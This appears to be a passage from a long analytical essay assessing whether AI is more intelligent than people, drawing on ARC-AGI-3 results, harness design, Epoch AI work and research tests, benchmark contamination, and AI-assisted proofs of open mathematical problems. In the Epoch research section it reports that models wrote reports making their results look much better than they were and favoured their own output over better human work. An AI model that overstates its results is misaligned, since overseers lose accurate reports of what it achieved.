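A model that takes 20 moves on a level where people took 10 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 moves scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. A model that beats the human baseline can score slightly above 100% on a level, which can offset a slower level, but no game can score above 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

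The designers count moves because each one gives the player information and carries some risk, so someone who needs few moves has learned quickly. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning time and computation carry no penalty. A model may deliberate at length before each move, while the human testers had to work against a clock.

### Who the human testers were

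ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public (458 according to another of its pages) at a centre in San Francisco, and did not select them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 per game solved. Each person had one attempt at each game. Staff encouraged them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Participants received the same brief prompt as the models, and nobody mentioned AI. About ten people tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them had solved completely.

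ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, meaning that some people solved each game. The typical tester did much worse. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. Testers solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another.

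In *momom2's Shortform*, LessWrong user momom2 complains that the human baseline comes only from people who succeeded, and calls the contrast between people and AI "basically p-hacking", or analysing data until they give the desired result. The complaint about the baseline is fair, because the baseline for the last level of a hard game is the median of only the players who completed it, and they are probably better than average. ARC Prize also excluded sessions in which people rushed through with little effort. A score of 100% therefore means playing as well as a good player, which makes it harder for a machine to reach.

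However, the choice of baseline cannot explain why models did so much worse than ordinary people in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 with 0.10%. ARC Prize stopped a model once it had used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, so every completed level earned at least (1/5)², or 4%. To average 0.50%, Opus 4.6 must have completed at most an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily.

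### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* table shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 99.95% for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September and 100.00% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

These figures come from different setups. ARC Prize's standard setup gives every model the same minimal software, while a "provider adapter" lets a model use memory features that its developer designed.

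| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Sources differ slightly on Fable 5.2's score with the standard setup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gave 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and Faisal (2026) gave 81.2% in *ARC Prize 2026*. Both scores are higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's on that setup. ARC Prize's table does not specify the setup for its 97.7% score, but that score is so far above the other two that it presumably comes from the adapter.

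With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also learned the games more efficiently than people did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that machines would still need many more moves than people, even when they eventually won. But it found that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

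Astra's notes from the standard setup show how it does this. It reduced each game to a compact code of its own, which recorded where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. In one game it wrote down the lengths of several moving parts, then listed in order which to extend and which to shorten. This is a general method for learning the rules of a small world. That game is public, so Astra may have seen it in training, but Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from games that ARC Prize does not publish.

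### Why the setup changes the score

A language model has no memory of earlier requests except what the surrounding software, called a harness, sends back to it. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the model's visible replies, which can include notes for later moves, but discards its hidden reasoning after each move. The provider adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and compresses older material when the conversation grows too long.

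In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. So forgetting probably accounts for most of the points Astra lost in the standard setup, and failure to work out the games for only a few.

ARC Prize thinks that an AGI should be able to solve the games with the minimal harness, and that a shared interface is the fairest way to compare different companies' models. But the adapter may be fairer for comparing a model with people, because human testers remember what they were thinking one move ago.

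Other additions would make the comparison with people less fair. ARC Prize tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For the maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle fights and predict the patrols. The human testers couldn't write programs and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as measuring the model and its tools together.

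A harness can also contain a person's solution to a particular game. A team at Duke University built a harness around Opus 4.6 after studying three public games. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game it scored 0% both ways. The harness evidently supplied a strategy for some games and nothing useful for others. The objection that a person supplied the solution applies much less to the provider adapter, because it raises scores across the whole private set.

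People have nevertheless drawn the wrong conclusion from scores in different setups. OpenAI declared that the AGI era had begun based on the 99.9% result, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% in a harness that discarded its reasoning after every action. The rise from 7.8% to 99.9% therefore reflects both a better model and better memory. Comparing 7.8% with 62.7% is closer to a fair comparison, and still shows a very large improvement in under two months.

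The machine was also more expensive than people. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. At those prices, a firm that wanted these games played would still hire people.

### What the result does not prove

ARC Prize calls Astra's performance a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It explains that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and success on 135 games of one type demonstrates this for only one type of skill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar point in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, where he accuses enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, inferring that a whole has some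 property because its parts do.

This caution is justified, but it can make premise 2 hard to refute. ARC Prize says the gap between AI and human-level AGI is by definition a moving target, and it replaces its benchmark as models catch up. When it released the human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By September, a machine was ahead of the human baseline from the same data. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether machines can invent new ideas. Designers will usually be able to find something people still do better. If they search seriously and find nothing, that will be stronger evidence against premise 2 than a perfect score on any one benchmark.

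### Tests on real work

Games with fixed rules differ greatly from most jobs, so some researchers test models on work that somebody needed done. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, drew tasks from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff graded the output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the six recent models they tried met that standard on any task.

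GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Yet the two models are roughly equal on Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks, so a difference that matters a great deal to an employer hardly appears in conventional scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a concern for any proposal to let a model check itself.

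Epoch's test is the best evidence here that premise 2 still holds for broad professional ability. A model that beat people at nearly everything would do at least one of these tasks as well as Epoch expects. But the test compares models with what Epoch expects of its employees, and employees do not always meet expectations, especially on a first draft. The tasks are also a small sample of what people do for a living, since they all come from one organisation that works mostly on AI.

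The result gives less support to premise 1, the claim that AI will displace people only if it is more intelligent than they are. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor, so Epoch could replace a contractor on that task with a model that would not pass as an employee on any task. Employers compare a machine with the person they would otherwise pay, who is often not their best worker.

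### Tests on research

Research is a harder test because nobody knows the answer in advance, and a model that has read everything may still be unable to find something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found. The models had not seen the human method, and they ran experiments costing thousands of dollars.

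Epoch compared how much each model's method improved training with how much the human method did. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models also wrote reports that made their results look much better than they were.

The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because Epoch compared them with a human method already known to work, while many researchers must have tried to improve training and achieved little. A fairer baseline would be a group of researchers given the same question and budget. The 2026 test TasteVal had such a group of experts for the narrower task of choosing experiments, and Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed them.

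Epoch's test also stops measuring invention once the human method appears in models' training data, as it had for two newer models that Epoch tried. They did better than the first two but still did not fully solve the task. To test invention again, Epoch will need another human discovery that is not in the models' training data.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this difficulty by using two research questions that people had studied but not yet published on. AI agents did all the engineering for both. The original authors judged the results and rejected both.

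Two rejections are weak evidence that machines are worse than people at research. Leading machine learning conferences reject most papers that people submit, and an author may judge a rival answer to his own question harshly. The study is better evidence of where the agents fell short. They could build and run what the research needed, which until recently took up much of a researcher's time, but they could not turn it into a result that experts accepted. This agrees with Epoch's finding that models struggle to tell which findings matter.

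### Contamination and faulty questions

A model can also do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the questions or the answers. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid when developers train on much of the internet. Landgrebe and Smith describe a test for it in which researchers hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject is enough to find the right answer but not to work out which wrong answer the examiner chose, so a model that fills in the hidden option correctly has probably seen the question. Some commercial models did fill it in correctly. But a review of 55 studies found that no detection method works reliably in all circumstances.

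Faulty questions can also distort scores. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes the project's own automated tests. Top systems were scoring near 80% when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). Some tests rejected working fixes. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions without looking them up.

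OpenAI chose those 138 problems because the model failed them, so the 59.4% fault rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the 500, and the problems OpenAI did not examine may include more. Contamination raises a model's score, while tests that reject working repairs lower it. An 80% score on this benchmark might be too high or too low, and nobody can tell which without checking the problems individually.

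A newer version, SWE-bench Pro, includes code that was never public. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, while similar models scored more than 70% on the older version. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the drop.

Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could have happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used static puzzles. A model generates new puzzles of the same kind, solves them and checks its solutions, and the developer then trains it on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the model has practised almost every type of puzzle. There is some evidence that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had this kind of practice. ARC's puzzles encode colours as numbers, and while solving one, the model correctly wrote that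 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although nobody had told it the code or named the benchmark.

The private ARC-AGI-3 games are meant to differ from the public ones, and ARC Prize tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official scores, but it cannot see everything a company does in training. Purpose-built systems can do well, since a team called Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Practice on similar games may account for some of the frontier models' progress between March and September. If so, the result would still be meaningful, because people who play many video games also learn new ones faster, but the scores would overstate how efficiently the models learn in general.

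### Goodhart's law

These problems are examples of Goodhart's law, which usually says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once governments used them for control. A benchmark is informative as long as the easiest way to raise the score is to improve the ability it is meant to measure, but companies competing on the score look for easier ways to raise it.

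Landgrebe and Smith give the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies privately entered many variants of a model and published only the best score. If a company enters 20 equally good variants and luck typically moves each score up or down by about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 19 points above that variant's true level, without any improvement to the model.

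Landgrebe and Smith go too far when they conclude from all this that benchmarks do not show that machines are acquiring general abilities. Contamination explains success on questions that a model has seen, but it cannot explain a new proof of an open problem, or success at a game that only ARC Prize had. Goodhart's law does undermine the inference from a high score on a famous test to similar ability elsewhere. Epoch's work test is less vulnerable to this problem because few developers will have trained for the tasks of one small organisation, and the models did worst on it.

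### Whether models have a general factor

Psychologists can measure how well performance on one test predicts performance on others. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well in arithmetic and spatial puzzles. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, $g$, explains it. Statisticians calculate $g$ as the weighted total of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. With five tests, this total would capture 100% of the differences if the tests all ranked people identically, and 20% if the tests were uncorrelated. In people it usually captures 40–60%.

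Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, a general factor accounted for 90% of the differences among 19 models. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which is a simpler explanation for this result than models having more general intelligence than people do. Similarly, if a psychologist tested children aged five to fifteen together, the older children would do better on every test and the general factor would look very large. The models also learned from much the same text.

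Krakauer therefore compared models from the same period, using four of the benchmarks. The general factor captured 92% of the differences among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80% among seven from the following six months. It captured only 64% among models from late 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that the newer models, which reason at length before answering, had begun to specialise, so skill at difficult reasoning no longer went together with broad knowledge.

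This may be true, but the last figure, 64%, rests on only four models, and Krakauer warns that such a small sample cannot confirm the change. If four models got random scores on four tests, a "general factor" would still capture roughly 60% of the differences on average, because there are so few models. So we can't tell from the 64% how much of the general factor is left, or whether any is.

Even finding a general factor would not settle premise 2, because it describes which scores rise and fall together, not how high they are. Models' scores could show a strong general factor even if every model were worse than a child, and a machine with very uneven abilities could still beat people at everything. The factor does matter for how far one can generalise from a result. Employers use a single test to select people because it predicts performance on other tasks. That is not a safe assumption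 for models, since two that tie on Epoch's index differ by 17 points on its work tests.

### How fast lists of failures go out of date

Defenders of premise 2 often point to things that AI cannot do. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a review for governments led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, listed some tasks that look easy but that AI systems struggled with. These included counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work.

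ARC-AGI-3 requires something like the last two. A player has to understand how objects move around a grid, and to notice and correct mistakes in their idea of the rules, sometimes over hundreds of moves. In March models could hardly do this, but by September one did it more efficiently than the human baseline. A coloured grid is much simpler than a kitchen or a building site, so the remark about physical space may still be true of robots. But at least part of the list was no longer true by the autumn.

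*ARC-AGI-3* became outdated just as quickly. In the spring, the paper said that reasoning models worked only where they had enough knowledge of the subject and exact feedback on their answers, and that this was a key reason they fell short of AGI. Astra then learned games that gave no instructions and little feedback before the player won a level.

A list of failures describes only the models that existed at the time of testing, and developers can use it to decide what to work on next. Epoch's October result has the same limitation, since newer models had replaced GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 by the time it appeared. Epoch's November test supports premise 2 more strongly because it used the leading public models of that month, and because poor judgement about one's own work is harder to train away than a weakness at games, where the rules determine who has won.

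## Mathematical problems that people had not solved

An open mathematical problem is a harder and in some ways cleaner test than a benchmark. No model can have memorised the answer, because nobody has found it. The model is compared with every expert who has tried the problem, often over decades. Marking requires almost no judgement if the proof is written in a language a computer can check. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solving seven such problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. The mathematician Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers", according to The Week's *Proof*. Between September and November 2026, AI played a large part in solving two of them.

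The usual language for checking is Lean. Its users write a statement and every step of its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from axioms. One computer can check another's work without circularity here because, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, the kernel follows fixed rules and does not guess as a language model does. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

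Lean cannot check whether the statement is the one people meant. Suppose somebody wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but types "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean will accept a very short proof of this trivial statement. So people still have to read the statement, though not the whole proof.

People hear about the open problems that AI solves and seldom about the ones it fails to solve, so the cases below show what AI can do but not how often it succeeds.

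### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

- $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, and the left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid.
- $-\nabla p$ is the push from high pressure towards low pressure.
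- $\nu\,\Delta u$ is viscosity, the friction that evens out differences in speed.
- $f$ is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller.
- $\nabla\cdot u = 0$ means that the fluid does not compress.

For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. When a motion becomes infinitely fast, the force needed to balance the equation usually becomes infinite too. In OpenAI's vortex, the other terms in the equation grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

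OpenAI's staff began on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents, all running an unreleased model, to work on every Millennium problem still open. About 100 agents soon proved blowup for the Euler equations, which are the Navier-Stokes equations without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier-Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used another AI tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, their combined running time was about a century. One of OpenAI's researchers put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s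 $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The agents also had a human strategy to follow. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had worked out how to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows so that together they blow up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, and the remaining step was to make the force they used smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta that the two were the heroes of the story.

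Credit for that last step is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems with several AI models, including OpenAI's, and announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI did. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took up the problem after learning about their method. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. If their ideas reached the model, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can be original. It would still be evidence of great ability, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof of a somewhat easier version of the prize problem.

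On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, blowup with no outside force. Zero is a smooth force, so their result also settles the question OpenAI answered. They also published, with Matei Coiculescu, a readable proof for the unforced Euler equations. Tao (2026) notes heavy use of AI in both proofs in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Both have Lean versions.

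### Two results in computer science

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about the advantage quantum computers have over ordinary ones. Suppose a computer must answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits, using as few looks at the string as possible. For some specially structured questions, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that without such structure the advantage mostly disappears, so that on most inputs an ordinary computer can get nearly the same answer with only moderately more looks.

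They reasoned that a quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most twice the number of looks. They conjectured that unless such a polynomial is almost constant, at least one bit substantially influences its value. If so, an ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, then the most influential of the rest, and soon have an answer that is probably right.

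The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November 2026. The Quantum Insider (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the startup's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

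The other result is a method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. For example, an engineer might need to link a set of towns by cable, given a price for every possible link. A simple method keeps adding the cheapest link that joins two towns not yet connected, but it requires sorting the prices, which takes time that grows faster than the number of links. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published a method whose average running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, but it depends on random choices. Nobody knew whether a method without randomness could match that speed.

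On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one that does. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They verified, simplified and clarified what the model produced. Researchers usually have good reason to claim credit for a famous result, so their statement that they deserve little of it is credible.

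### Six weeks to the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100, but only 7.8% of those up to a million. A formula called the logarithmic integral, $\mathrm{li}(x)$, estimates how many primes there are up to any number $x$. For a million it gives about 78,628, which is about 130 more than the true count of 78,498.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how large this error can get. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the primes, and the points at which this function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis places all of them on a single line, where the real part of the variable is 1/2. Each zero adds a kind of wave to the error, and the wave grows faster if the zero's real part is larger. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true,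 then for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the true number of primes up to $x$. For a million, the right side is about 550. Mathematicians had proved many other theorems that also depended on the hypothesis, and hardly anyone doubted that it was true.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the real part of every zero is below some fixed number less than 1. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even this proved in his lifetime (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). Alpöge's timeline for the full proof runs from that announcement to 16 November, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths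 groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) dates the discovery to late on 15 November. Alpöge published on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading.

The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem. Stepanov constructs a polynomial that equals zero at every point he wants to count. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 points. If the polynomial equals zero ten times over at each point, there can be at most 100. This repetition, called multiplicity, lowers the limit, but it depends on differentiation, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or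 1,000 for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published no ordinary paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The certification rests on four findings:

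1. The statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people have reported.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the statements.
4. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

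The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems include the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are relatives of the zeta function and describe, for example, the primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

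On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves exactly the same theorems. Alpöge had said that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language, a figure he later called a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts it at 60,000 pages.

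People can check the proof much better than they can understand it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but his draft of 22 November still relies on thirteen assumptions that it does not prove. Alpöge says that he has not mastered all the mathematics either, and the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something counts as a proof only if it gives people insight. Mathematicians have good reason to want insight, since they hoped to learn why the hypothesis is true, but this dispute is about what to call a proof. The checks leave no serious doubt that the hypothesis is true, and the argument was just as hard to find whether or not it counts as a proof.

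### The jockey and the horse

Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a newspaper report that Off the Kuff reproduces.

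The comparison fits in one way, because a jockey is much slower than the horse but still affects whether it wins. It may understate Claude's part, since horses do not suggest the route. How much Alpöge contributed is hard to tell from outside. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that he has not published his prompts or how much computing he used.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, published on 22 November, Gary Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have solved the problem alone and needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. He concludes that the result does not mean AGI has arrived, because an AGI would not have needed the guidance.

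The last step holds AGI to too high a standard. If AGI means a machine about as capable as the median person, it could easily need help with the Riemann hypothesis, as the median person certainly would. Marcus's claim that the human was indispensable is more plausible, but Alpöge's involvement shows only that he helped. To find out whether Claude needed him, someone would have to give the same model the same problem without him.

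An earlier attempt came close to that experiment. In the summer of 2026, Claude worked on the zeros of the zeta function while the people overseeing it did little more than tell it to "believe in itself" and "keep going", Scientific American reported. It directed 60 copies of itself and tried 650 ideas that failed. It obtained a partial result, but James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, saw no way to extend those approaches to the full hypothesis. The comparison suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered a great deal, but it does not isolate his contribution, because he also had OpenAI's October result to build on and used an unreleased version of Claude.

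### Masullo's unfinished proof

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, has spent almost 12 years working without AI on a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released an incomplete 940-page draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, called the draft credible and without major gaps, but Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says that substantial gaps remain. Masullo says it is not ready to submit. He avoided AI partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without crediting him.

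If Masullo's proof can be completed, it will show that one person could solve the problem without a machine, even though nobody had done so before. It would not show that people are as good at this as machines, since he needed years and Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks.

### Better at some mathematics, alone, or in general

Strong evidence now supports the claim that AI beats any person at parts of mathematics. Four of these results came within one month, and in each case AI supplied steps that specialists had looked for and not found. The best evidence is the method for connecting networks, because its human authors credit AI with the main ideas. The Navier-Stokes result is weaker evidence of originality, because the agents followed Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician, told The Straits Times in September that AI was not yet making the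 creative leaps that produce new mathematics (*What AI means for the fate of mathematics*, 2026). Claude's long chain of lifts may be such a leap, but mathematicians have not yet understood enough of the proof to say. These results also do not show that AI is better than people at other parts of mathematics, such as choosing good questions or explaining answers.

It is less clear whether AI can do this alone, partly because that depends on what counts as help. In all of these cases, people picked the problem and decided when to stop. If choosing the problem doesn't count as help, the network method and the Aaronson-Ambainis proof come closest to independent work. OpenAI's staff steered the Navier-Stokes agents by moving them between problems and passing on the agents' own results, which is more like managing a research group than doing its mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis result is the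 most famous of these, but it gives the least support to the claim that AI can work alone.

None of these cases shows that AI is superior in general, since all of them are in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an impressive feat by a special-purpose system that led to little else. The comparison fails in one respect, because Claude also writes software and analyses documents. But a model can attempt many kinds of task and do some much better than others. These proofs therefore refute premise 2 only if "more intelligent than humans" means superior in a narrow field, as chess programs already were.

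### Whether the skill extends to anything testable

More importantly, Marcus argues that Claude and Alpöge could check their work using Lean and Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable, so he expects AI to progress more slowly there.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same fact. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building AI. He calls the Riemann hypothesis the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, because people had named it as a warning sign long before anyone could suspect AI companies of picking problems that suited their models. He compares the proof to a private company announcing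 that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade, though the same process might soon produce material that is.

The canary argument answers the worry about selection, since nobody chose this problem because it was easy for AI. But people chose it because it was hard, and solving a hard mathematical problem does not necessarily predict performance elsewhere. AI research is a good test of Yudkowsky's view, because developers can measure whether a new training method works. In Epoch AI's October test, two models fell far short of a method people had found. Those models were older than the one Alpöge used, so the result is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

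Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree less than they appear to. Both think that AI will improve fastest where it can check its work, and they differ mainly on how widely it can do so. The time each check takes and the harm it could do also matter. Rubinstein's final check of the short Riemann proof took five hours, and an AI can discard hundreds of bad ideas in mathematics without harming anyone. A medical trial, by contrast, can take years and may harm patients.

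Even in science, a test of a theory can mislead for a long time. Interviewing Tao in *Terence Tao*, Patel points out that Copernicus's model of the solar system, which used circular orbits, predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older model with the earth at the centre. Training a machine only for accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy's model.

Most decisions are harder to check than proofs. The Riemann hypothesis has had an exact statement since 1859, but nobody has written an exact statement of "good government", which Bartlett's proposal would require. A judge who refuses bail never finds out what the defendant would have done if released. Some parts of decisions, however, resemble mathematics. Once a company has decided which towns to connect and knows the price of every link, a computer can confirm that a plan is the cheapest, but not that the company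 should build the network.

Mathematicians can accept Claude's proof without trusting Claude or understanding its argument, because the kernel checks every step. A minister who takes a machine's advice on interest rates has no such check, and has to rely on how well the machine's earlier advice turned out and how well people have done with the same kind of decision.

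## Studies comparing human and machine judgement

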